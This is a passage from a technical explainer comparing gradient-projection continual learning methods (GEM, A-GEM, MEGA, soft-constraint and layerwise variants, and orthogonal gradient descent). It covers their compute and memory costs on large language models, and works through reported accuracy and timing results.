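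Storing one text per task in the episodic memory instead of 64 would reduce the computation for the reference gradients to about 0.6 times that for the new batch. But the gradients would also be far less reliable. In the bound Liu and colleagues proved, the part of the error that depends on the size of the episodic memory would grow eightfold. The gradients would still take up 280 GB, because each has P entries regardless of how many examples are used to compute it.

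GEM could also save memory by discarding gradients and recomputing them when needed, but this would add to the passes, which already take most of the time. The sign test needs only g and one reference gradient at a time. The final sum equals the gradient of L_new + Σ v_k L_k with the multipliers held fixed, so one more weighted pass over the memory produces it without stored gradients. The quadratic program, however, needs the inner product of every pair of reference gradients. Twenty tasks form 190 pairs, so with room for only two or three gradients, GEM would have to recompute the same ones repeatedly.

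### Many GPUs, accumulated batches and a solver on the CPU

Developers usually train large models on many GPUs and often shard the parameters, so that each GPU permanently holds only a slice of the weights and of each gradient. This eases the memory problem, because the 280 GB spread over 64 GPUs come to 4.4 GB on each. The inner products also require little communication. Each GPU can compute them for its own slice, and the GPUs then only have to add up their partial results, which for 20 tasks means exchanging 230 numbers.

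The GPUs have to add their partial dot products before testing the sign. If each GPU tested and projected its own slice of the gradient separately, each slice of each old task's gradient would impose its own constraint. The update would still satisfy GEM's original constraints, since non-negative partial dot products have a non-negative sum. But the constraints would be stricter than necessary, and the result of training would depend on the number of GPUs.

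Sharding adds data traffic to each extra pass. The GPUs normally have to collect the full weights from each other twice per pass, once going forward and once going backward, and then combine their gradients. With 14 GB of weights and 14 GB of gradients, each GPU receives about 42 GB of data per pass. Computing twenty separate reference gradients therefore adds about 840 GB of traffic per GPU to every step. Merging all the stored texts into one pass would avoid most of this traffic, but it would produce a single averaged gradient instead of the twenty that GEM needs.

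Gradient accumulation can reduce GEM's overhead relative to ordinary training. When a batch is too large for the GPU's memory, the training program splits it into smaller pieces, adds up their gradients and updates the parameters once at the end. The parameters don't change between pieces, so GEM needs only one set of reference gradients for the whole batch. With 32 new texts per update, the 1,280 stored texts would take 40 times as much compute as the new batch. With 512, they would take 2.5 times as much.

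The program should then add up all the pieces before projecting. Suppose one old task has the reference gradient (1, 0) and two pieces have the gradients (−1, 1) and (2, 1). The pieces' gradients sum to (1, 2), which doesn't conflict with the old task, so GEM would leave it unchanged. Projecting each piece first would turn (−1, 1) into (0, 1) and make the sum (2, 2). This sum is also safe for the old task, but the early projection changes the update to correct a conflict that would have cancelled out, with no benefit to first order.

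Running the solver on the CPU can also slow GEM down. Whenever a gradient violates a constraint, Facebook's code copies all the reference gradients from the GPU to the CPU and converts them to 64-bit numbers. It computes the inner products and solves the quadratic program there, then copies the projected gradient back to the GPU. On the twentieth task of Split CIFAR-100, the converted gradients take 169 MB, which is manageable. Twenty gradients of a 7-billion-parameter model would take 1.1 terabytes, and the code would have to copy and convert them at nearly every step.

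Tekmen and colleagues name the CPU solver as one reason GEM is impractical for large language models. The GPU can avoid most of this overhead without changing the method, because the solver doesn't need the long vectors. The GPU can compute the 230 inner products, send less than 2 KB to the CPU and get 20 multipliers back. This would eliminate the large transfer, though the GPU would still have to wait for the multipliers.

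### Measured training times

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato timed their methods on a CPU, using small networks on the two MNIST benchmarks. The times are in seconds and cover the whole sequence of 20 tasks.

| Method | Permuted MNIST | Rotated MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| One network, tasks in sequence | 11 | 11 |
| Separate small network per task | 11 | 16 |
| Shared network, separate input layers | 14 | 13 |
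| GEM | 77 | 135 |
| EWC | 179 | 169 |

GEM took 7 and 12 times as long as plain training, although it passed about 240 times as many images through the network. It stored 256 images per task and had an average of 9.5 earlier tasks to check. The time grew less than the number of images because a step on ten tiny images is largely fixed overhead, and a processor handles 256 images at once far more efficiently than ten.

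The table also shows GEM ahead of EWC, and Lopez-Paz and Ranzato conclude that GEM needs less computation. They attribute its efficiency to the small dual problem and identify computing the gradients of previous tasks as the bottleneck. But the comparison depends heavily on how they programmed EWC. Their code computes a separate penalty over all the weights for each earlier task, so on the last task it evaluates 19 penalties at every step. When a batch contains only ten small images, these penalties can easily take more computation than the training pass itself.

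Chaudhry and colleagues got the opposite result on a GPU. Their comparison includes A-GEM, which is the variant with one averaged constraint, and progressive networks, which add new layers for each task. They used the MNIST and CIFAR benchmarks, as well as photographs of 200 kinds of birds (Split CUB) and 50 kinds of animals (Split AWA). Training times are again in seconds. In the memory formulas, T is the total number of tasks and H is the number of values the hidden layers produce for one example.

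| Method | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR-100 | Split CUB | Split AWA | Memory during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 186 | 105 | 54 | 4,123 | P + bH |
| EWC | 403 | 250 | 72 | 4,136 | 4P + bH |
| Progressive networks | 510 | 409 | out of memory | out of memory | 2PT + bHT |
| GEM | 3,442 | 5,238 | not given | not given | PT + (b + m)H |
| A-GEM | 477 | 449 | 420 | 5,221 | 2P + (b + m)H |

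Here GEM took 8.5 times as long as EWC on Permuted MNIST and 21 times as long on Split CIFAR-100. In the memory formula, EWC's use doesn't grow with the number of tasks, which suggests that this version combined all the old penalties into one. That would explain much of the reversal from the 2017 result, which is therefore poor evidence that GEM is faster than EWC in general.

Compared with plain training, GEM took 18.5 times as long on Permuted MNIST and 50 times as long on Split CIFAR-100. The second figure is close to the factor of 53 from counting images, probably by coincidence. For most of the sequence, A-GEM passed at least 256 stored images through the network at each step, yet took only 4.3 times as long as plain training. The GPU evidently handled large batches much more efficiently than small ones, so the number of images is a poor predictor of training time.

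A-GEM's times give a better estimate of how long the passes take. A-GEM makes one reference pass per step, over at least as many stored images as GEM uses for a single task. On Split CIFAR-100 it took 344 seconds longer than plain training, so one reference pass per step should add no more than that. After the first task, GEM makes 8.5 such passes per step on average. Together with plain training, they should take at most about 3,000 seconds, but GEM took 5,238. The same calculation accounts for about 2,700 of GEM's 3,442 seconds on Permuted MNIST.

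Copying gradients to the CPU and solving the quadratic program there are likely causes of the remaining time, which is about two fifths on Split CIFAR-100 and a quarter on Permuted MNIST. The calculation assumes that Chaudhry and colleagues ran both methods with comparable software, which may not be true. Facebook's GEM code switches off cuDNN, a library that speeds up convolutions on NVIDIA GPUs. If Chaudhry and colleagues timed GEM with this code, some of the gap on Split CIFAR-100 comes from the disabled library rather than the method. For small networks, a careless implementation can add nearly as much time as the extra passes.

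On Split AWA, A-GEM took only 27% longer than plain training, although its reference batches of 128 images were much larger than the training batches of 10. So most of the training time probably went to something other than computing gradients. The table has no GEM times for the two larger datasets, so it can't show how the gap between GEM and A-GEM changes with bigger networks.

Chaudhry and colleagues also write that A-GEM needs about a tenth of GEM's memory. This matches the ratio of PT to 2P with 20 tasks, so it covers the gradients but not the hidden layers. In the small CIFAR network, the convolutional hidden layers produce about 192,000 values per image. With these included, the formulas give 37 million numbers for GEM and 17 million for A-GEM, a ratio of about two. The tenfold saving is realistic only when the gradients take up much more space than the hidden layers.

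### Seven, twelve or a hundred times faster

According to the same table, A-GEM trained 7.2 times as fast as GEM on Permuted MNIST and 11.7 times as fast on Split CIFAR-100. But the paper's text twice gives the speedup as about 100 times, without explaining the difference.

Both methods' times include plain training, which slightly lowers the ratio in the table. On Permuted MNIST, GEM adds 3,256 seconds to plain training and A-GEM adds 291, so the ratio of extra time is 11. On Split CIFAR-100 it is 15.

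The gap also widens during training, because GEM's time per step grows with the number of tasks while A-GEM's levels off. If GEM's extra time per step grew in proportion to the number of earlier tasks, it would be twice its average on the last task, and the factors would be about 22 and 30. Even if all of the extra time grew with the square of the number of tasks, as the number of inner products between reference gradients does, the factors would reach only 33 and 43.

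A speedup of 100 times or more is plausible for the projection alone, since A-GEM replaces GEM's quadratic program with one inner product and a subtraction. Tekmen and colleagues timed only the projection on a small language model with adapters and found that GEM was about 9,000 times slower than A-GEM. The sentence may therefore be attributing the projection's speedup to the whole step.

The figure of about 100 could also come from counting examples. On the last CIFAR task, GEM processes 1,040 stored images, which is 104 times the size of a training batch. The ratio between the two methods' memory passes would be about 100 if A-GEM used a reference batch of only 10 images, but its reference batches in these experiments were much larger. The figure may also be left over from an earlier set of measurements. The factors of 7 and 12 are the ones to use for total training time because they come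 directly from reported times.

### Timings on language models

*GEM-Style Constraints for PEFT* measures GEM's projection time on the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 language model. Tekmen and colleagues trained only low-rank adapters, small matrices added to the frozen weights, and an exact projection took about 2 seconds on average. With roughly 2 million trainable adapter parameters and at most two earlier tasks, the formula gives about 30 million operations, which a CPU can do in a small fraction of a second, so nearly all of the 2 seconds must be overhead. The measurement covers only the projection routine, so the passes over stored examples would take additional time.

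*From Weights to Features* (2026) reports step times for larger models, though not for GEM. It used Gemma-2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, and adapters with 864 million trainable parameters. On one GPU, a plain step with a batch of eight took 1.70 seconds. EWC stores a copy of the old parameters and an importance value for each, which added about 7 GB of GPU memory but raised the time only to 1.80 seconds. Moving these records to the CPU freed GPU memory but raised the time to 5.42 seconds, because they had to be copied to the GPU at every step.

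At 1.70 seconds for eight texts, or about 0.21 seconds each, a GEM memory of 20 tasks with 64 texts each would add roughly 270 seconds to every step. Even a single text per task would add more than 4 seconds. The twenty reference gradients for the adapters would take 69 GB in 32-bit numbers. Moving them to the CPU would probably be slow, since EWC lost 3.6 seconds per step with a tenth of that amount.

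Training all the weights requires much more memory. For a model with 27 billion parameters, *From Weights to Features* puts EWC's records at 216 GB per task and calls this impractical. Twenty 16-bit reference gradients for the same model would take 1,080 GB. Methods that constrain updates without passes over old data can take far less time. In *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks*, Kim and Choi (2026) report that a step using stored input directions takes 1.25 to 1.33 times as long as a plain step, on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

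## Reducing the constraints to one

Averaged gradient episodic memory (A-GEM) replaces GEM's separate constraints with a single constraint on the average loss of all earlier tasks. At each step, it draws one random batch from the stored examples of all earlier tasks and computes a reference gradient, g_ref, on that batch. If g · g_ref is non-negative, A-GEM takes an ordinary step with g. If it is negative, A-GEM removes the part of g that points against g_ref before taking the step.

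Chaudhry and colleagues designed A-GEM to reduce GEM's computation and memory use. It stores only one reference gradient, regardless of the number of tasks, and the extra computation depends only on the size of the reference batch.

### The formula

With one constraint, GEM's quadratic program becomes

minimize ½‖z − g‖² subject to z · g_ref ≥ 0

As before, the solution has the form z = g + v g_ref with v ≥ 0. If g already satisfies the constraint, v is zero. Otherwise the nearest permitted vector lies on the boundary, where z · g_ref = 0. Substituting for z gives g · g_ref + v (g_ref · g_ref) = 0, and solving for v gives

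z = g − ((g · g_ref) / (g_ref · g_ref)) g_ref

In the worked example for GEM, the gradients were g = (−1, 0.5, 1), g_1 = (1, 0, 0) and g_2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The average of g_1 and g_2 is g_ref = (0.8, 0.4, 0). Its inner product with g is −0.6 and its squared length is 0.8, so v = 0.75 and z = (−0.4, 0.8, 1). The table gives the first-order change in each loss for a step with η = 0.1, with GEM's margin set to zero.

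| Update | Vector | First old task | Second old task | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprojected | (−1, 0.5, 1) | +0.1 | +0.02 | −0.225 |
| GEM | (0, 0.5, 1) | 0 | −0.04 | −0.125 |
| A-GEM | (−0.4, 0.8, 1) | +0.04 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

A-GEM keeps the average old loss constant, but only because the second task's improvement offsets the first task's decline. The model learns the new task faster than it does with GEM. In general, A-GEM is at least as fast as GEM on the new task if g_ref is the average of GEM's reference gradients. Any vector that satisfies all of GEM's constraints also satisfies A-GEM's, so A-GEM never has to move farther from g than GEM does.

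Averaging can also hide a conflict completely. Suppose g has an inner product of −1 with one old task's gradient and +0.1 with each of 18 others. The average is slightly positive, so A-GEM makes no correction, and the update harms the one task as much as it would without A-GEM. Tasks with larger gradients also count for more in the average.

### Average accuracy and the worst-hit task

Besides GEM and A-GEM, Chaudhry and colleagues tested stochastic GEM (S-GEM), which picks one earlier task at random at each step and enforces only that task's constraint. The table gives final average accuracy and the forgetting measure F.

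| Method | Permuted MNIST, accuracy | Permuted MNIST, F | Split CIFAR-100, accuracy | Split CIFAR-100, F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected training | 47.9% | 0.51 | 42.9% | 0.25 |
| GEM | 89.5% | 0.06 | 61.2% | 0.06 |
| A-GEM | 89.1% | 0.06 | 62.3% | 0.07 |
| S-GEM | 88.2% | 0.08 | 56.2% | 0.12 |
| All tasks shuffled together | 95.3% | n/a | 68.3% | n/a |

GEM and A-GEM are practically level here. The difference on CIFAR-100 is about as large as the spread between runs.

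GEM's stronger guarantee should make it better than A-GEM on the task that suffers most, and it did on the stored examples. On CIFAR-100, the worst forgetting on any task's stored images was 0.05 with GEM and 0.15 with A-GEM. On test images, the worst forgetting was almost the same, at 0.14 with GEM and 0.15 with A-GEM. The memory held only 13 images per class, so protecting them did little to prevent forgetting on other images of the same class.

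Chaudhry and colleagues also expected A-GEM to have higher average accuracy than GEM, because GEM can block a step that harms one old task but lowers the average loss on old tasks. There is little evidence for this, and on Permuted MNIST, GEM was slightly more accurate even on the stored examples (99.5% against 99.3% for A-GEM).

A-GEM intervenes less often than GEM. As tasks accumulated, its rate of constraint violations leveled off much lower, because the average gradient can conflict with the new gradient only if at least one past task's gradient does. The looser constraint may have helped the model learn new tasks on Permuted MNIST, where accuracy on a new task averaged 0.29 over its first ten batches with A-GEM and 0.23 with GEM. On CIFAR-100, the averages were 0.35 with A-GEM and 0.36 with GEM.

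A later comparison, in *Layerwise Optimization by Gradient Decomposition for Continual Learning* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), is less favorable to A-GEM. It used GEM's original training setup, with its smaller network for MNIST. After a single pass over Permuted MNIST, GEM reached 81.9% accuracy and A-GEM 76.4%. The gap shrank to 1.2 points with three passes per task, and on CIFAR-100 it was half a point after a single pass. Averaging seems to reduce accuracy more when each task gets little training.

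### How many examples the average needs

On CIFAR-100, A-GEM's reference batch was 1,300 images, which is as many as the memories of 20 tasks hold at 65 images each. Only 16 earlier tasks had stored anything by the end, so A-GEM had the entire memory available at every step, just as GEM did. The result is therefore not evidence that a small random batch is enough. A-GEM saved computation by merging the passes and dropping the quadratic program. On Permuted MNIST, the reference batch was 256 images, about as many as a single task's memory, so A-GEM used far fewer examples than GEM.

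Guo, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Schemes for Episodic Memory-based Lifelong Learning*, ran A-GEM on Split CIFAR-100 with a reference batch of 256, a fifth of the original size. It performed nearly as well. Accuracy was 61.3%, a point below the original result and well within the spread between runs, and forgetting was 0.09 instead of 0.07.

S-GEM's weak result on CIFAR-100 suggests that a reference gradient should cover many tasks. In the worked example, S-GEM gives the same update as GEM if it draws the first task. If it draws the second, the update is (−0.88, 0.66, 1), which still does 88% of the original harm to the first task. With 16 earlier tasks, each is drawn, and so protected in this way, on only one step in 16 on average. But Tang and colleagues found a much smaller gap on CIFAR-100, with 64.2% for S-GEM and 65.3% for A-GEM, and the two were within 0.3 points of each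 other on their other three benchmarks. Even if the gap is small, there is little reason to prefer S-GEM, because it needs one reference gradient per step, just as A-GEM does.

### Weighting the gradients by their losses

GEM and A-GEM both add some multiple of the reference gradients to g and keep the weight of g at 1. Guo and colleagues object that this doesn't account for how well the network is performing. If the network has nearly learned the new task, its updates could focus on the old tasks, even when the gradients don't conflict.

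Their first rule, MEGA-I, compares the loss L_new on the current batch with the loss L_ref on the batch from memory:

z = g + (L_ref / L_new) g_ref if L_new > ε

z = g_ref if L_new ≤ ε

The threshold ε is between 0.00001 and 0.1, and Guo and colleagues chose it using three separate tasks. Above the threshold, the old tasks can still weigh more than the new one. For example, if the loss on memory is 1 and the new loss is 0.5, the old tasks get twice the weight of the new one. Sodhani and colleagues reproduce the formula but explain, not quite correctly, that the new task should weigh more than the old ones above the threshold.

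MEGA-I has no sign test, so it adds the reference gradient at every step, but it has no first-order guarantee that the average old loss won't rise. In the worked example, A-GEM needs a weight of 0.75 on g_ref to hold that loss constant. If L_ref is less than three quarters of L_new, MEGA-I gives g_ref a smaller weight and the average old loss rises. This is most likely at the start of a new task, when the new loss is high and the old losses are still low. De Lange and colleagues observed the sharpest drops in old accuracy at the same stage.

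MEGA-II instead rotates g toward g_ref and keeps the length of g. Let β be the angle of this rotation and φ the angle between g and g_ref. The rule chooses the β that maximizes

L_new cos β + L_ref cos(φ − β)

MEGA-II's update points in the same direction as L_new g/‖g‖ + L_ref g_ref/‖g_ref‖. This amounts to scaling both gradients to length 1 before weighting them by their losses, so the new task's gradient can't dominate the direction just by being longer.

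Guo and colleagues also ran both rules without the loss information. The table gives final average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR-100 | Split CUB | Split AWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-GEM | 89.32 | 61.28 | 61.82 | 44.95 |
| MEGA-I with both weights fixed at 1 | 90.66 | 64.65 | 79.44 | 53.60 |
| MEGA-I | 91.10 | 66.10 | 79.67 | 54.82 |
| MEGA-II with both losses treated as equal | 91.15 | 58.04 | 68.60 | 47.95 |
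| MEGA-II | 91.21 | 66.12 | 80.58 | 54.28 |

Most of MEGA-I's advantage over A-GEM comes from adding the reference gradient at every step. On the bird photographs of Split CUB, this accounts for 17.6 of the 17.9 points. The loss ratio itself adds between 0.2 and 1.5 points. (With both weights at 1, the method is simply experience replay, which a later section compares with projection.)

MEGA-II depends much more on the losses. Without them, it performed worse than A-GEM on CIFAR-100, perhaps because the memory gradient is short and noisy when the network still performs well on the old tasks, and scaling it to length 1 amplifies the noise.

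When each task had only 200 to 600 examples, MEGA-II beat MEGA-I. Guo and colleagues attribute this to long new-task gradients, which dominate MEGA-I's sum. Their measurements support this only weakly, because the new-task gradient was longer than the reference gradient at about 99% of steps with 200 examples per task and still at 96% with 55,000.

### Asking for improvement instead of no harm

Another way to favor the old tasks is to demand a positive inner product. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Episodic Memory with a Soft Constraint for Continual Learning*, first scale both gradients to length 1, giving ĝ and ĝ_ref, and then require z · ĝ_ref ≥ ε for some ε between 0 and 1. (This ε has nothing to do with MEGA's threshold.) The same derivation as for A-GEM gives

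z = ĝ − (ĝ · ĝ_ref − ε) ĝ_ref

The inner product of z with ĝ_ref is then exactly ε, so each corrected step lowers the average old loss to first order, but GEM's margin γ can leave an inner product at zero. In the worked example, setting ε = 0.5 gives z ≈ (0.18, 0.76, 0.67), which helps both old tasks, while at ε = 0.07 the first component is about −0.20 and the first task still gets worse.

However, a corrected step can now raise the new task's loss, which a plain projection never does to first order. With ε = 0.5, this happens when the angle between the two gradients exceeds about 141 degrees.

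Hu and colleagues reported 63.9% accuracy with the soft constraint on Split CIFAR-100, compared with 58.6% for A-GEM, and 91.3% on Permuted MNIST, compared with 89.8%. The gains were larger on the two photograph benchmarks, where accuracy on old tasks improved during later training. On Split CUB, backward transfer was +13.8 points with the soft constraint and −4.2 with A-GEM.

Three details make these numbers somewhat less convincing. The best ε was 0.5 on CIFAR-100 but 0.07 on Permuted MNIST, so it needs tuning for each problem. The search also selected ε by final average accuracy, the same measure that the paper reports. Finally, A-GEM's 58.6% is well below the 62.3% that Chaudhry and colleagues measured.

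The algorithm applies the formula only when the inner product is negative, and otherwise takes a step with the original g. An inner product between 0 and ε therefore breaks the stated constraint without triggering a correction. The algorithm also rescales the gradient to length 1, but only for corrected steps. If g has length 0.1, a conflict makes the step roughly ten times as long. Hu and colleagues don't test this scaling separately, so some of the improvement may come from the changed step size.

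A simpler version without ε averages ĝ and ĝ_ref when they conflict. It reached 62.1% on CIFAR-100 and 90.7% on Permuted MNIST, recovering more than half of the soft constraint's gain on both.

### One constraint per layer

A-GEM can also apply its test and formula to each layer of the network separately. This requires no extra passes over stored examples, because the reference gradient already contains a part for every layer.

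Suppose the inner product is +5 in one layer and −3 in another. The total is +2, so A-GEM makes no correction, and a step with η = 0.1 lowers the average old loss by 0.2. The layerwise version removes the conflict in the second layer, so the same step lowers the loss by 0.5. Tang and colleagues found that the layerwise version raised accuracy for both methods on all four of their benchmarks.

| Method | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 | Split CIFAR-100 | Split tinyImageNet |
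|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-GEM | 76.4 | 75.8 | 65.3 | 33.5 |
| A-GEM, layer by layer | 77.1 | 76.5 | 66.8 | 35.6 |
| GEM | 81.9 | 76.8 | 65.8 | 34.2 |
| GEM, layer by layer | 82.7 | 77.4 | 67.9 | 35.8 |

On the last two benchmarks, layerwise A-GEM beat ordinary GEM, at a fraction of the memory.

The layerwise constraints may help because they are stricter and so push the old losses down further, as with the finer constraints that Liu and colleagues added to GEM. Tang and colleagues argue instead that layers with large gradients otherwise dominate the test, although nothing shows that these layers matter more. This explanation is less likely because the change in the loss is, to first order, the sum over all layers, so layers with large gradients do matter more.

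Tang and colleagues' full method is meant to recover the per-task protection that averaging gives up. It splits each old gradient into the average and a remainder specific to that task. The update must not conflict with the average and must be orthogonal to every remainder, so to first order all old losses change by the same amount, and one cannot rise while another falls. In the worked example, this gives (0, 0, 1), the fully orthogonal vector that GEM avoids by using inequalities.

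With layerwise updates, the full method reached 69.3% on CIFAR-100. Its best version enforced orthogonality only along the few most important directions, because accuracy fell when it used more than about five, even though performance on old tasks kept improving. But the method needs a separate gradient for every old task, so it loses A-GEM's main efficiency gain and avoids only the quadratic program.

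### Reusing a reference gradient

A-GEM still adds a pass over stored examples to every step. A method that also replays old examples can avoid this extra pass by using the replay gradient as g_ref. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* does this because a separate batch would double the number of stored examples to process.

The other option is to reuse a reference gradient for several steps. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, where they aimed to train language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests without losing general abilities. Every K steps, their method computes one reference gradient from 200 examples of helpful answers and another from 200 examples of truthful answers. Until the next refresh, it removes the components of each safety gradient that lie along these two directions. Unlike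 A-GEM, it does this even when the gradients do not conflict.

The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. SimpleQA tests short factual questions, StrongReject tests refusal of harmful requests, and IFEval tests instruction following. All scores are percentages.

| Steps between refreshes | SimpleQA | StrongReject | IFEval | MMLU |
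|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.49 | 80.59 | 59.89 | 72.36 |
| 5 | 3.35 | 72.64 | 63.40 | 72.79 |
| 10 | 2.91 | 65.04 | 61.92 | 72.93 |
| Never refreshed | 1.50 | 65.07 | 60.81 | 74.93 |
| No projection | 1.57 | 63.60 | 63.22 | 73.43 |

The original model scored 3.33% on SimpleQA. Refreshing the reference gradients every five steps preserved this score, while computing them only at the start of training worked no better than training without projection. The run took only about 78 steps (10,000 examples in batches of 128) at a very low learning rate, so a reference gradient can become useless quickly. However, the MMLU score was highest without any refresh, and instruction following showed no clear trend.

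The same experiments also tested averaging in a large model. Merging the two kinds of examples into one reference gradient gave 3.28% on SimpleQA, compared with 3.35% for two separate gradients. Instruction following fell from 63.4% with separate gradients to 61.0% with the merged one. The merged score was slightly more than two points below training without projection.

The method slows training even when refreshes are infrequent. In ordinary supervised training with a refresh every 30 steps, it increased the number of input tokens by 11% and training time by 61%, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. The extra tokens can't explain most of the added time, which probably comes from the projection itself or from how the software runs it across eight GPUs. Mixing in 10,000 general examples took even longer, at 4 hours 5 minutes.

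## Storing gradient directions instead of old examples

Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) protects earlier tasks without reusing their examples in later training. At the end of each task, it computes and stores the directions in parameter space that most change the network's outputs on a sample of that task's examples. It then removes the part of every later gradient that lies along any stored direction. Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues developed the method in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019) for cases where old data is no longer available, for instance for privacy reasons.

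### Gradients of outputs, not losses

A classifier computes one score per class and converts the scores into probabilities. Let f_j(x; θ) be the score of class j on example x and a_j its probability, and let y_j be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient of the loss on x is

∇L = Σ (a_j − y_j) ∇f_j(x; θ), with j running over the classes

If the network gives the correct class a probability of 99%, the factor for that class is −0.01 and the other factors add up to 0.01. The loss gradient is then close to zero, even though the scores depend on the parameters as strongly as before. OGD therefore stores the score gradients ∇f_j instead.

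When a method averages loss gradients over many examples, the few that the network still gets wrong dominate the average because their gradients are larger. Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, object that the best-learned material then gets the least protection. Small gradients would not cause this problem if each example had its own stored vector, because a projection depends only on the vector's direction.

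Each image has one output gradient per class. Farajtabar and colleagues compared three ways of choosing among these gradients on two tasks of Rotated MNIST. The table gives percentage accuracy on the first task after training on the second.

| Gradients stored for each image | 20 stored in total | 200 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for every class | 75.7 | 79.9 | 86.6 |
| One for the average score | 75.3 | 75.5 | 77.7 |
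| One for the correct class | 76.4 | 82.9 | 87.1 |

Storing only the gradient for the correct class worked best, probably because the same number of gradients then covers ten times as many images. The paper uses 200 gradients per task and mentions diminishing returns beyond that, but increasing the number to 2,000 still added four points.

### Removing every stored direction

The stored gradients usually overlap, so OGD first makes them orthogonal with the Gram–Schmidt procedure. It keeps the first gradient u_1 as v_1 and subtracts from each later one its components along all the vectors before it:

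v_i = u_i − Σ ((u_i · v_j) / (v_j · v_j)) v_j, with j running from 1 to i − 1

A new gradient g then becomes

g̃ = g − Σ ((g · v_i) / (v_i · v_i)) v_i

where the sum runs over the stored vectors of all earlier tasks.

Suppose g_1 = (1, 0, 0) and g_2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0) from the GEM example are now the gradients of the correct class's score on two old images. Gram–Schmidt turns them into (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0), and removing both directions from g = (−1, 0.5, 1) leaves (0, 0, 1). Subtracting the components of g along g_1 and g_2 without first applying Gram–Schmidt would give (0.12, 0.66, 1), which isn't orthogonal to either gradient.

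The projected step still lowers the new loss, for the same reason as in GEM. The removed part, g − g̃, is a combination of stored vectors, so it is orthogonal to g̃ and g · g̃ = ‖g̃‖². In the example with η = 0.1, the loss falls by 0.1, compared with 0.125 for GEM and 0.225 without projection. *Semantic Projection for Continual Self-Evolution of Language Agents* (2026) points out that this guarantees progress only if g̃ is not zero. If g lies entirely within the span of the stored directions, the network learns nothing from that batch.

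OGD has no sign test. In the example, an ordinary step would raise the two correct-class scores by 0.1 and 0.02, which would help the old task as long as the other classes' scores didn't rise too. OGD blocks this step just as it would block the opposite one. GEM's inequalities let old tasks improve, but OGD's equalities hold every stored score still to first order, including scores on images that the network got wrong. (OGD also measures angles in plain parameter space, whereas *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) measures them by their effect on the output probabilities.)

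### Less computation, more storage

OGD computes the output gradients once, at the end of each task, so later training needs no passes over old examples. Those passes were by far the largest part of GEM's computation. With N stored directions and P parameters, each projection takes about 4NP operations, half for the inner products and half for the subtractions. For the language model with 7 billion parameters, projecting against 200 directions requires 5.6 × 10¹² operations per step, about 0.4% of the computation for the new batch. With 20 earlier tasks and 4,000 directions, the share rises to about 8%.

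The obstacle to this method is the memory it needs. Each direction takes 14 GB in 16-bit numbers, so 200 directions for one task take 2.8 TB, enough to fill 35 GPUs with 80 GB each. Twenty tasks would need 56 TB, 200 times as much as GEM's twenty reference gradients.

Those 200 directions would also cover very little text, because a language model makes a prediction at every token and each prediction has its own output gradients. If each direction protects one prediction, 200 directions cover a fifth of a 1,000-token text. Building subspaces from each layer's inputs avoids most of this storage.

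### Results on MNIST

Farajtabar and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on five tasks, with five passes over each. The table shows the final percent accuracy on each Permuted MNIST task.

| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 60.6 | 77.6 | 79.9 | 87.7 | 92.4 |
| EWC | 64.5 | 77.1 | 80.4 | 87.9 | 93.0 |
| A-GEM | 85.5 | 87.0 | 89.6 | 91.2 | 93.9 |
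| OGD | 79.5 | 88.9 | 89.6 | 91.8 | 92.4 |
| Training on all tasks so far | 93.2 | 91.5 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 88.4 |

OGD kept most of the accuracy that plain training lost, and it learned the last task just as well. It matched A-GEM on every task except the first, where it was six points behind. On five Rotated MNIST tasks, with angles from 0 to 40 degrees, OGD beat A-GEM on the first task, 75.6% to 72.6%. All methods did much worse when the rotation between tasks exceeded 90 degrees.

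OGD stored 200 gradients per task, and A-GEM stored the same number of examples. OGD's store took more than 100 times as much memory, because a gradient of this network has about 90,000 entries, while an MNIST image has 784 pixels.

OGD's best result was on Split MNIST, which divides the ten digits into five pairs. Its average accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 93.5% for A-GEM and 94.3% for plain training. But each pair had its own output layer. *SketchOGD* (Min, Wright and colleagues, 2023) used one output layer for all pairs, and A-GEM then reached 90.5%, while OGD reached only 71.4% even with 4,800 stored gradients. The two experiments also differ in the amount of data and training, but the shared output layer is a likely cause of the reversal, because new tasks then have to use the same output scores that OGD is meant to keep unchanged.

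### How stored directions go out of date

OGD computes each direction at the parameters the network had when the task ended and keeps using it as the parameters move away, so the old task's outputs can still change. For example, a network might output the product of two weights, a × b, with both weights at 1 when the old task ends. The output gradient is then (b, a) = (1, 1), so OGD allows movement along (1, −1). If a rises by t and b falls by t, the output becomes (1 + t)(1 − t) = 1 − t², which is 0.99 at t = 0.1 and 0.75 at t = 0.5.

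Smaller steps would not prevent this drop, because the error depends on the total distance from the old parameters. If OGD recomputed the direction after every step, the weights would roughly follow the curve a × b = 1, and smaller steps would follow it more closely. With stored directions, a low learning rate helps mainly by keeping the network near its old parameters. Farajtabar and colleagues used a rate of 0.001 and found that OGD sometimes performed worse than A-GEM at higher rates.

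The problem is easier to see on longer sequences. Doan and colleagues trained on fifteen rotations of MNIST, each 5 degrees further than the last. Their variant, PCA-OGD, stores the main directions of a large sample of gradients instead of a few individual gradients. The table gives final accuracy on four of the tasks, in percent.

| Method | Task 1 | Task 5 | Task 10 | Task 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
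| Plain training | 25.6 | 49.1 | 84.4 | 92.7 |
| A-GEM | 65.5 | 79.4 | 89.6 | 92.7 |
| OGD | 44.2 | 69.8 | 90.1 | 91.9 |
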